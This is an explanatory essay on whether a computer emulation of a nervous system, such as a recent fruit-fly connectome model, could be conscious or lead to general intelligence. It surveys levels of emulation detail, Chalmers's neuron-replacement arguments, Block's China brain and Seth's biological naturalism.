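# Simulated brains: whether an emulated nervous system could be conscious, and whether it could lead to artificial general intelligence

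## What a simulated brain is and what is being asked

A brain simulation is a computer model of a nervous system. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) linked 172,433 simulated neurons according to a map of one fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The network steered a virtual fly body around walls to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas, but only 18% when they shuffled which neuron connects to which. In both versions, however, hand-written rules produced the gait and worked out the turns.

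Neuroscientists build models like this to find out how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its wiring. Philosophers and AI researchers also ask whether a good enough model of a human brain, running on a computer, would have experiences of its own, and whether it could do any mental work a person can do. Both answers depend on what the computer reproduces when it runs the model.

### Neurons, spikes and a few steps of arithmetic

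A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It holds a voltage across its outer membrane. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Some neurotransmitters push the receiving neuron towards its threshold (excitation) and others hold it back (inhibition).

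A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly's brain about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Complete connectomes exist only for small organisms, the same report says. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) notes that even a complete connectome shows which neurons are linked and by how many synapses, but not the strength and speed of each link or the chemical surroundings in which it works.

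The modeller has to get those numbers from somewhere else. Minnick and colleagues took theirs from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, who treated every neuron in the fly's brain as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Such a unit has no shape and no chemistry. It amounts to two changing numbers: a voltage *v*, and a synaptic drive *g* that jumps when spikes come in and then dies away. Left alone, *v* leaks back to a resting value of −52 millivolts (mV). At each small time step Δt the computer works out new values from the old ones:

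*v*(new) = *v* + (Δt / 20 ms) × (−52 mV − *v* + *g*)

*g*(new) = *g* − (Δt / 5 ms) × *g*

The 20 ms and 5 ms set how quickly the voltage and the drive decay. Each excitatory synapse adds 0.275 mV to *g* when a spike arrives, and each inhibitory one subtracts the same amount. Suppose that neuron A has 200 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, that B is at rest, and that A fires once. After a delay of 1.8 ms the spike reaches B and raises *g* by 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. With time steps of 1 ms, B then goes through these values:

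| Time after the spike arrives | Drive *g* (mV) | Voltage *v* (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 55.0 | −52.00 |
| 1 ms | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 ms | 35.2 | −47.19 |
| 3 ms | 28.2 | −45.67 |
| 4 ms | 22.5 | −44.58 |

The threshold is −45 mV, so at the fourth step the program records a spike for B. It resets *v* to −52 mV and *g* to zero, ignores any input to B for the next 2.2 ms, and sends B's spike to every neuron that B connects to. If A had made only 100 synapses onto B, the voltage would have peaked near −47.5 mV and B would not have spiked. Minnick and colleagues used a finer step of 0.1 ms, which puts B's spike a little after 4 ms, and their computer repeated the update for every neuron in the network.

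These units are crude. For example, Shiu and colleagues set every neuron's resting activity to zero, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless some other input is already driving it. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is the company Eon Systems' account of an earlier virtual fly built on the same brain model. It acknowledges that the model lacks the variety of ion channels (the pores that let charge through the membrane) and the signal processing inside a neuron's branches. Hormonal changes and learning are also largely missing.

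### Simulation, emulation and physical duplicate

"Brain simulation" covers any computer model of a nervous system, however rough. An emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics at some stated level of detail, so that its behaviour follows from them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, took the word from computer science, where an emulator is a program that mimics another machine by reproducing its low-level workings. A chatbot trained on one woman's letters might answer much as she would, but it would not emulate her brain, because nothing inside it would correspond to her neurons.

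Sandberg and Bostrom also give stricter definitions of simulation and emulation. Let *f* be the rule that turns the original system's present state and input into its next state. A second system simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if its own update rule is also *f*, once each of its states has been paired with one state of the original. Brains probably don't fit this definition of emulation, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs that begin almost alike soon drift apart. The roadmap therefore sets a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

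Zanichelli and colleagues list the requirements for a minimal brain emulation. It must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (units without shape, like the one above) and run at the timescale of spikes. The fly network does well on most of these. But it arguably misses the requirement on cell types, because it gives every neuron the same threshold and decay times, and a neuron's transmitter determines only the sign of its output.

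A physical duplicate, unlike an emulation, is a second brain made of the same kinds of cells and molecules in the same arrangement. Its membranes have real voltages across them, whereas an emulation stores a number, such as −44.58, that the program treats as a voltage. The transistors that hold the number have voltages of their own. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a one-to-one material copy would seem to meet every standard of success they could think of, except possibly being the same person as the original. Few people who accept that brains give rise to experience would deny that the copy has experiences, so the dispute is about the emulation.

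### How much detail

How detailed an emulation must be depends on which features of the brain are essential to how it functions, and the roadmap sets out eleven possible levels of detail. The last column of the table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at each level, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). They call the estimates debatable and accurate only to an order of magnitude.

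| Level | What it keeps | What it leaves out | 2008 estimate (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information and what the brain does with it | Anatomy | None given |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions as working units and the links between them | Everything inside a region | None given |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | Individual spikes | 10¹⁵ |
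| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes, firing properties and changing synapses | Ion channels and the detailed flow of currents | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Those concentrations, compartment by compartment | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁵ |
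| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and levels of gene expression | How proteins join into complexes | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of those complexes | Where they sit in the cell | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations and the cell's inner geometry | Individual molecules | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | Quantum interactions | 10⁴³ |
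| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing on this list | None given |

The estimates come from multiplication. At level 3, for instance, the roadmap assumes 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation per update, and a hundred updates a second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale simulation would need roughly 10¹⁹ operations per second, and they regard memory and the speed of links between processors as the tighter limits.

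The fly network is at the simple end of level 4 because most of its synapses never change. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* that divides each neuron into several electrical compartments. This brings it closer to level 5, but *C. elegans* has only a tiny fraction of the fly's neurons.

A model's level of detail determines how much its builder must understand about the brain, as well as how much computing power it needs. A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builder has to know what each region or module computes, and nobody knows that for most of the brain. A fine-grained model needs far more measurements and arithmetic but, at least in principle, much less insight, because the large-scale activity should emerge once every part and local rule is in place. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a team could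 therefore emulate a brain successfully and still not know how it produces intelligence or consciousness.

All of this assumes that a brain can be simulated at some level of detail without modelling everything below it. The roadmap calls this condition scale separation, meaning that the larger and slower processes in a system do not depend on the details of the smaller and faster ones. Computers meet this condition, so one can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its wires. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, a model that skips the small eddies will get the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to resemble turbulence at every scale.

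In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants, who were already interested in emulation, leaned towards levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. There has been little progress since then on how much detail an emulation needs. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on mapping the brain's wiring, says there is still no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

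### Consciousness, intelligence and AGI

What counts as "good enough" also depends on the purpose. The roadmap's criteria for success progress from an inventory of the brain's parts, through activity typical of a brain (such as a sleep or waking state), to the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then to the behaviour and memories of one individual. Sandberg and Bostrom list subjective experience of the same kind as the original's separately, as "mind emulation". They left it unexamined because of its conceptual difficulties, but noted that it assumes multiple realisability, the idea that different physical materials can give rise to the same mental state.

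Conscious here means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. There is something it is like to be a conscious system. Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and one can measure it roughly by what a system does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of mental work that people can do.

None of these definitions mentions the others. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report that sorts theories of consciousness by what each takes to matter, holds that consciousness and intelligence are in principle independent. A faithful emulation of a mouse might feel pain but be unable to do accounts, while a program that does them faultlessly might feel nothing. The two may still go together in practice. Chandaria and colleagues argue that many of the features theorists look for as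 signs of consciousness are also needed for general intelligence, though they call this thesis speculative and highly contested. Their calculations also show that competence alone says little about whether a system is conscious. The probability they calculate that today's language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theory of consciousness one favours and how one reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions and is not an estimate of the true value.

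### Four questions

The topic splits into four questions. Can a computer reproduce the dynamics of a brain, and at what level of detail? Would the result be conscious? Would it be generally intelligent? Does any of this matter for how AGI arrives, given that companies are already pursuing it through machine learning, which fits programs to data without copying a particular brain?

Answering one of these questions only partly settles the others. If no level of detail can capture a brain's dynamics, emulation cannot lead to AGI, though other methods still might. If an emulation reproduced the full range of human behaviour and learning, there would be little doubt that it was intelligent, but it might still not be conscious. Consciousness might require a more detailed model than behaviour does, and on some views no model running on an ordinary computer could be conscious, however detailed it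 was. Even a perfect emulation would not affect when AGI arrived if machine learning had already produced it.

Most of the dispute about consciousness is over which features of a brain produce it, and there are four main views. Computational functionalism holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so a sufficiently detailed emulation would be conscious on any machine able to run it. Biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on properties of living organisms that computation alone does not supply. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system, with its amount measured by a quantity written Φ, so whether an emulation would be conscious depends on the computer's circuits and not on the program they run. The fourth view is that consciousness depends on some physical process in the brain,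 perhaps a quantum one, that a digital program can describe but not produce.

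## The view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On this view, pain is the state that tissue damage tends to cause and that leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop. Anything that played this role in the right surroundings would be pain, whether it was made of cells or circuits. Computational functionalists add that these roles are computational. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues against computational functionalism but acknowledges that many people accept it, often without saying so. Butlin, Long and colleagues took it as their starting point in an influential 2023 review of whether AI could be conscious, and were open about how much their conclusions depend on it.

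One of the best-known defences of this view is by the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he proposes a principle of organisational invariance, under which any system that has the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, will have experiences of exactly the same kind.

### What has to be the same

A functional organisation, in Chalmers's sense, consists of a set number of components, the states each can be in, and rules that determine the outputs and how each component's next state depends on the present states of the others and on outside inputs. It doesn't matter what the components are made of. Neuron B in the fly model, for example, has a voltage, a drive and a rule for updating them. A pair of leaking buckets could replace it if their water levels changed by the same rule and they tipped over at the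 same threshold.

Chalmers counts a level of detail as "fine enough" if it determines how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron description probably suffices. Two systems are functional duplicates, which he calls isomorphs, if they share their organisation at this level and are in corresponding states at the time. Their states must correspond because a sleeping twin might share someone's organisation but not that person's current experience.

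It follows that an emulation of a conscious brain is also conscious if it is as detailed as the principle requires and the computer really has parts that affect one another in the corresponding pattern. Such a computer is a functional duplicate of the brain, so it has the same experiences. The second condition raises the problem of implementation, which is disputed separately.

Matching the brain's behaviour from the outside is not enough on most versions of the view. A giant table that listed a response to every possible history of inputs might behave just as a person does. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, ran into this problem with a definition of their own. They had counted two states *x* and *y* of a system as the same functional state when no future input could tell them apart:

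*x* ~ *y* if and only if *o*(δ\*(*x*, *w*)) = *o*(δ\*(*y*, *w*)) for every input sequence *w*

Here δ\*(*x*, *w*) is the state that the system reaches from *x* after the inputs *w*, and *o* is the output it gives there. By this test, a brain and a table with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same structure. Kanai and Ma now also require the two systems to match under internal interventions. If someone disturbs a circuit in the brain and the corresponding part of the emulation, the effects on the rest of each system must also correspond. A table would fail this added requirement.

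### One neuron at a time

Chalmers uses a story about replacing a brain bit by bit to try to show that denying his principle has implausible consequences, though he doesn't claim to prove the principle. Several philosophers had told such stories before him. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) recounts a version that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1988. In it, a surgeon works down through a patient's brain, switching control of each thin layer to a computer model of it and removing the tissue once the patient confirms that nothing feels different.

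Chalmers replaces single neurons. The first chip needs tiny sensors that pick up electrical and chemical signals and effectors that give them out again. When a neighbouring neuron goes too, the two chips can communicate digitally, and eventually only the edges of the system, where it meets the body, need any chemistry. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The person is conscious at the start.
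2. For any neuron there could be a device that gives the same outputs as the neuron for the same inputs, in every situation.
3. Swapping one for the other leaves the brain's functional organisation as it was, so the person's behaviour and reasoning stay the same.
4. If the all-silicon brain at the end has no experiences, then either experience vanishes at a single swap or it fades over many.
5. It does not vanish at a single swap.
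6. It does not fade over many.
7. So the all-silicon brain is conscious.

Chalmers allows that experience might fade by degrees, then gives separate reasons for thinking that it doesn't. People sometimes shorten his argument to the claim that if one swap makes no difference, a billion swaps can't either. That would be a bad argument, because the same reasoning would show that one grain of sand is a heap.

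He defends step 5 by arguing that a sudden loss would make a whole field of experience depend on one neuron, or even on a few molecules within it. Swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth would switch the experience on and off. No known fundamental law contains such a jump.

Sebastián and Martínez replied in 2024 with a toy equation, which Mogensen (2025) examines in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Suppose that *H* is the vividness of experience, *L* tracks the number of active neurons, and *H* changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵. When *L* is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls, this stable value drops to about 0.71 at *L* = −0.25. Below that, the only stable value is 0, so losing one more neuron could end experience altogether. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it does, *H* still passes through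 every value on its way to 0, at a speed that the equation alone doesn't determine. Experience would still fade, and the main dispute is over step 6.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe who is at a basketball game, halfway through the replacement. If qualia fade, Joe sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his functional organisation hasn't changed. He sincerely judges his experiences to be vivid, so he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, even though he is conscious, rational and attentive.

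Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. When experience fades in ordinary life, the way the person functions changes too. People falling asleep, for instance, don't usually think they are wide awake. Joe's judgements about his experience, however, don't match it at all, although nothing in his thinking has broken down. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience more plausibly never faded.

At best this shows that the silicon brain has some experience. It might still see blue where the original person saw red. Chalmers's second thought experiment, dancing qualia, addresses this possibility. Suppose the two do differ in this way, and imagine a line of intermediate brains with 10% replaced, 20% replaced and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so two neighbours in the line must have noticeably different experiences although they differ in only a tenth of their parts. Suppose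 the silicon circuit that distinguishes them is then installed in one person's head as a backup, with a switch that hands control from the neurons to the chips. When someone flips the switch, the apple on the desk turns from red to blue in that person's experience. If the switch is flipped repeatedly, the colours dance. But the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple, because both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way.

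Chalmers adds that the same thing might even be happening to everyone now. The molecules in a neuron change constantly while its function stays the same, so if qualia depended on anything beyond organisation, they could be shifting all the time without our noticing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks that consciousness requires neurons can reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron, while a chip isn't.

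The dancing qualia argument also has gaps, which Chalmers lists. It can't rule out differences in experience that are too small to notice, such as one between neighbouring shades of red, or differences that depend only on how fast a system runs or on its history. In 1995 Chalmers thought this was the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now puts more weight on the fading qualia argument.

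### Could experience change while beliefs stay fixed?

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about his or her own experience. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle tried to avoid the issue by supposing that the patient does notice, and realises with horror that he is going blind while he hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for this horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did. He is right unless beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain.

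Chalmers's opponents have a stronger reply if they accept that Joe's beliefs stay fixed but deny that this is absurd. Patients with Anton syndrome have a similar problem, since they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients are no longer reasoning properly, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block rejects this contrast. The processes by which Joe inspects his own experience are misfiring, so in a natural sense something is wrong with him. Calling him healthy because he is functionally identical to a healthy person assumes that only functional organisation matters, which is the point in dispute. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change.

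Block's objection weakens step 6 considerably. The rule that healthy people are roughly right about their experiences comes from observing people with ordinary brains, and nobody has observed a person whose brain is half silicon. Asking Joe wouldn't help, because he would report vivid experiences whether or not he had them. For the same reason, what Moravec's patient says is no evidence that the surgery is going well. Chalmers concedes that running the switch experiment would be pointless, since everyone knows in advance what the subject would say.

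In the LessWrong discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, one commenter defends step 6 by appealing to what causes people to talk about consciousness. If an emulation copied every synapse but left out whatever makes us conscious, the commenter would expect it to stop talking about consciousness or to talk about it differently. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if something else produced the same talk. Another participant replies that copying the synapses guarantees the same physical causes of the talk but leaves open whether experience is one of them. The coincidence argument therefore gives a reason to accept step 6 only to those who already think that experience helps cause what people say about it.

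Mogensen answers the fading argument without claiming that Joe is wrong about anything. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that the pattern must occur in neural tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it occurs in a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he never has a different experience, such as a faded one.

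If the surgeon replaced all the visual neurons first, Joe would presumably lose his sight but keep his hearing, and he would again be wrong about his own experience. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that no part of the pattern is conscious except as part of the whole. He admits this assumption is controversial, though Chalmers himself accepts a similar holism about experience.

### Could anything replace a neuron?

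Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, challenges step 2 on different grounds. She argues that a neuron does far more than turn incoming spikes into outgoing ones, and that this severely limits what could replace it. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes directly through cell membranes. Seth explains that a silicon substitute for a neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Neurons also remodel themselves as they work, and they exchange signals with astrocytes, cells once thought only to support neurons.

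Seth gives an example from Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who found that some spikes help protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Some of the cell's signalling therefore also helps keep it alive. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that if replacing neurons with chips inevitably changes how the brain works inside and how the person behaves, there is no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

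A functionalist can reply that a substitute needs to match only the effects that matter to the relevant organisation. A chip has no oxygen compounds to clear, but it could keep a running estimate of how much a real neuron would have built up and fire the protective spikes at the right moments. Chalmers makes a similar point about glia, the family of cells that includes astrocytes. He says that if they matter, they count as components and the surgeon replaces them too. An emulation would represent nitric oxide as a set of concentrations that the program updates from point to point. On Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, tracking chemical concentrations takes about ten million times the computing power of a spiking network.

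This reply does not establish how detailed a description of the relevant organisation must be. Chalmers includes enough detail to fix behaviour, but someone who thinks metabolism matters for consciousness has no reason to accept that standard. The reply also does not show that, if the description is fine enough, anything other than living cells could have the organisation. Cao points out that a brain's colour plays no part in its function, yet there is probably no set of green materials from which anyone could make a working duplicate. Similarly, silicon may be unable to reproduce the organisation, even if what a brain is made of does not matter in itself.

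The examples from Cao and Seth show that replacement would be hard, but not that it is impossible, as Seth accepts. Cao also notes that her case is compatible with organisational invariance, because the principle applies only to systems with the same organisation. Similarly, Chalmers argues that if no computer could calculate how neurons work, a silicon duplicate would be impossible but the principle would still be true. But if the laws of nature make a half-silicon brain impossible, Joe could never exist, and Seth doubts that imagining him can teach us much about the actual world.

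### The China brain

The most famous counterexample to functionalism is a system that duplicates the organisation of a human mind but may not be conscious. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block accuses functionalists of "liberalism", meaning that they attribute minds to things that don't have them. He was criticising an early version of functionalism that described a mind by a machine table, which lists the next state and the output for each combination of present state and input. In his example, *The China Brain*, the Chinese government agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. A billion people receive radios that link them to one another and to an artificial body, and each person handles one line of the table. The body then behaves as a person would. Block thinks it absurd to suppose that the nation as a whole feels pain when someone pricks the body's finger.

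Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people would be far too few. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), they put the number at 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ or more, a crowd so far beyond comprehension that intuitions about it are weak evidence. Only 100 million on-off units have about that many possible combined states, and a machine table needs at least one line for each. But the reply works only if the people are implementing a machine table. If each person plays a neuron instead, 86 billion people are enough, or a billion people playing 86 neurons each. This is also the version that tests Chalmers's principle, because it preserves the organisation of the brain's parts.

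Chalmers accepts the conclusion that Block finds absurd. He says it is just as strange that 10¹¹ neurons give rise to experience, yet they do, so strangeness is a poor guide. He also extends the replacement argument to the crowd by imagining neurons replaced one at a time with tiny people who do the same job. Halfway through, the system is in the same predicament as Joe. The tiny people can then take on each other's tasks until one person does everything, keeping written records of each neuron's state, which leads to something like Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers expects the experience to survive if the causal organisation does. The experience would belong to the whole system, and the tiny person would not share it.

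Functionalists who find that hard to accept can use Cao's reply to two related cases, a machine that looks up its answers and an ant colony that holds conversations. She denies that either could have a brain's functional organisation, given everything that neurons do. The same would apply to people with radios, who don't exchange nitric oxide as neurons do. But this reasoning may also rule out computers, so it is of little use to anyone who wants an emulation to be conscious.

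The China brain therefore doesn't refute organisational invariance, but defenders of the principle must accept that a crowd with the same organisation as a conscious brain would also be conscious. Anyone more certain that the crowd feels nothing than that Joe can't be mistaken about his own experience has a reason to reject the principle.

### What follows if every premise holds

If all the steps are sound, they show that any functional duplicate of a conscious brain would also be conscious. Chalmers claims that this holds as a law of nature, though he allows that a duplicate without experience is conceivable. He leaves open whether experience is anything more than the physical process.

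The conditional doesn't specify which features of the organisation matter, so it can't settle whether a system that falls short of duplication is conscious. The fly network, with its uniform neurons, is one such system. Kanai and Ma's main result is also a conditional. If consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then any system that realises that organisation is conscious, even if it is a simulation. They ask those who deny that a simulation is conscious to name the structure it lacks, but they do not claim that any present digital system has the necessary structure. To apply the conditional to an actual program, someone would have to measure a brain's organisation at the level of detail that matters, then show that the computer running the program has that organisation itself and not only a description of it.

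## The view that consciousness depends on being alive

Biological naturalists think that an emulation could copy a brain's computations perfectly and still leave out what makes the brain conscious. The name comes from Searle, who held that brains cause consciousness through specific biological powers, much as stomachs cause digestion. Seth summarizes this original version as the claim that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states but not reducible to them. Searle allowed that a machine could be conscious if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, but he thought that no machine could get them merely by running a program. He left the task of identifying those powers to neurobiologists.

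Searle also argued that whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, repeat the example of a changing voltage that one person could read as Beethoven's Fifth and another as a series of share prices. If Searle is right, computation can't be what makes a system conscious, because a person in pain is in pain however anyone interprets them. Ma and Kanai agree that the labels people give a voltage depend on the observer. But a voltage that opens a gate in a circuit does so whatever anyone calls it, and they argue that this pattern of causes and effects belongs to the device itself. If they are right, a machine can compute regardless of how anyone interprets it, but it doesn't follow that computing is enough for consciousness.

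In a 2025 article, Seth argues for "biological naturalism", by which he means the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, his prize-winning essay published in Noema magazine in January 2026, presents the same case for general readers. He says there that he has no conclusive argument for it.

### Brains have no separate software

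Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program gives the same results on any machine able to run it. Seth argues that brains have no such separation. Activity alters the synapses that carry it, neurotransmitters drift through the tissue, and each neuron rebuilds itself while it signals. For the same reason, he doubts that a chip could replace a neuron. He sees no obvious reason for evolution to have produced such a separation, since animals don't need to run one another's programs.

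Keeping software separate from hardware also takes energy, because a digital machine has to make sure that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed saving that energy through "mortal computation", in which a procedure depends on one particular piece of hardware and is lost when the hardware fails. Seth infers that brains, which use very little energy, must be doing mortal computation if they compute at all, so nobody could run the same computation elsewhere. Low energy use doesn't establish this. It suggests that a digital copy would need a lot of energy, which the builder of an emulation might accept. Seth's better argument is that the copy would involve different computations even if it gave the same outputs. He leaves open whether a computational functionalist should care about the difference.

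Neuroscientists could in principle measure how far the entanglement goes. Seth calls a high-level description of a system informationally closed if knowing the finer details would not improve its predictions, and causally closed if intervening on those details would give no further control over the high-level outcome. A properly working computer has both kinds of closure by design. If brains had both at the level of spikes, a spiking network could capture their dynamics and this argument would be much weaker. If brains had neither at any level above molecules, they would lack the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depends on. Seth thinks living systems may partly or wholly lack closure, but he presents this only as a possibility.

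Brains and computers also differ in how they depend on time. A program that simulates the fly's brain gives the same spikes whether each step takes the computer a microsecond or a million years. A neuron can't pause like that because it would decay. Seth thinks this matters because experience seems to flow rather than jump from state to state. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano agrees and, according to Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, concludes that digital computers cannot support the sense of passing time, though artificial systems with continuous dynamics of their own might. But a process that moves in steps could still produce an experience that seems smooth, so the apparent flow of experience is weak evidence about the process that produces it.

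### Feeling and staying alive

The arguments so far give reasons to doubt that computation is enough. They would be just as good if life had nothing to do with consciousness. Seth's positive case begins with predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they fail. On his account, what a person perceives is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals. In the simplest case, the guess is an average of the prediction and the signal, weighted by how reliable each is:

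best guess = (*w*ₚ × prediction + *w*ₛ × signal) / (*w*ₚ + *w*ₛ)

Suppose the prediction for body temperature is 37.0 °C, the signals indicate 36.4 °C, and the prediction has twice the weight. The best guess is then (2 × 37.0 + 36.4) / 3 = 36.8 °C. The brain can reduce the mismatch by revising the prediction, which is how it perceives. It can also hold the prediction at 37.0 °C and make the body shiver until the signals match it, so the prediction acts like a thermostat setting.

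Seth suggests that predictive brains may have evolved for this kind of control, since a brain's main function is to keep its body alive. He uses this idea to explain why emotions feel different from sights. Visual experience presents objects in space, as one would expect of guesses about the surroundings. Emotions and moods mostly present things as going well or badly, as one would expect of predictions that regulate the body. He suspects that a basic, shapeless feeling of being alive underlies them all.

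Regulation also happens inside single cells. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars rather than its own parts, and a computer doesn't make its own parts either.

To connect the self-producing cell with the perceiving brain, Seth turns to the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In this principle, free energy is a quantity *F* that depends on a system's sensory signals *s* and on its internal model of what causes them:

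*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

The term −ln *p*(*s*), called surprisal, is large when the signals are improbable under the model. *D* is never negative and measures how far the system's present guess about the causes lies from the ideal guess. An organism can therefore lower *F* by guessing better or by acting so that its signals become less surprising. Over the long run, average surprisal equals entropy, which measures how widely the system's states scatter. A fish that keeps *F* low stays within the narrow range of states in which it can survive.

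Metabolism also involves free energy, in the physicist's sense of energy available to do work. Seth suggests that the process that keeps cells alive and the process behind perception are, in some physical sense, the same. If so, perception extends to the chemistry of life, and it is hard to find a level at which living material merely carries out instructions. He acknowledges that researchers dispute both this equivalence and the larger claims made for the principle. Without the equivalence, *F* is a number that a suitable program could also minimise. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* argues that the principle, if correct, makes it more likely that language models are conscious.

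Even if feelings evolved to regulate bodies, that would not rule out a conscious emulation. Seth distinguishes the claim that we can understand consciousness only in the light of our nature as living things from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on living material, and he finds the weaker claim easier to defend. But the weaker claim is about how brains came to have the experiences they do, and an emulation would copy a brain that evolution had already shaped. Only the stronger claim is a reason to doubt that an emulation could be conscious. In support of the stronger claim, Seth points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all those creatures also have nervous systems and a long evolutionary history, so the pattern doesn't show that life is what matters.

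### What Seth says about emulation

Seth is more cautious about emulation than some summaries suggest. In his 2025 article, he writes that simulating the brain's mechanisms, whether exactly or approximately, would guarantee consciousness only if computation is sufficient for it. He doubts that it is, but acknowledges that his whole case may be wrong. MediaPost, reporting on remarks he made, stated without qualification that a brain simulated at any resolution would not be conscious.

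Seth also distinguishes simulating a mechanism from implementing it. Physically building the mechanisms behind consciousness, at the right level of detail, would by definition produce consciousness. The extreme case is a physical duplicate of the brain. Analogue circuits that physically reproduce some of the brain's processes lie somewhere between a duplicate and a program, and he does not think there need be a sharp boundary.

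The prospects for an emulation depend on what consciousness requires. Seth sets out several possibilities, and the table shows what each would imply.

| What consciousness depends on | Would an emulation on a digital computer be conscious? | Which other artificial systems might be? |
|---|---|---|
| The right computation, in any material that can carry it out | Yes, if it carries out that computation | Conventional AI with the right design |
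| A computation that only certain materials can carry out | Unclear, because it might only approximate the computation | Neuromorphic hardware (chips laid out like neurons and synapses) |
| Functional properties that are not computational, such as electromagnetic fields or exact timing | No guarantee, even if it simulates them well | A machine of another material that really has those properties |
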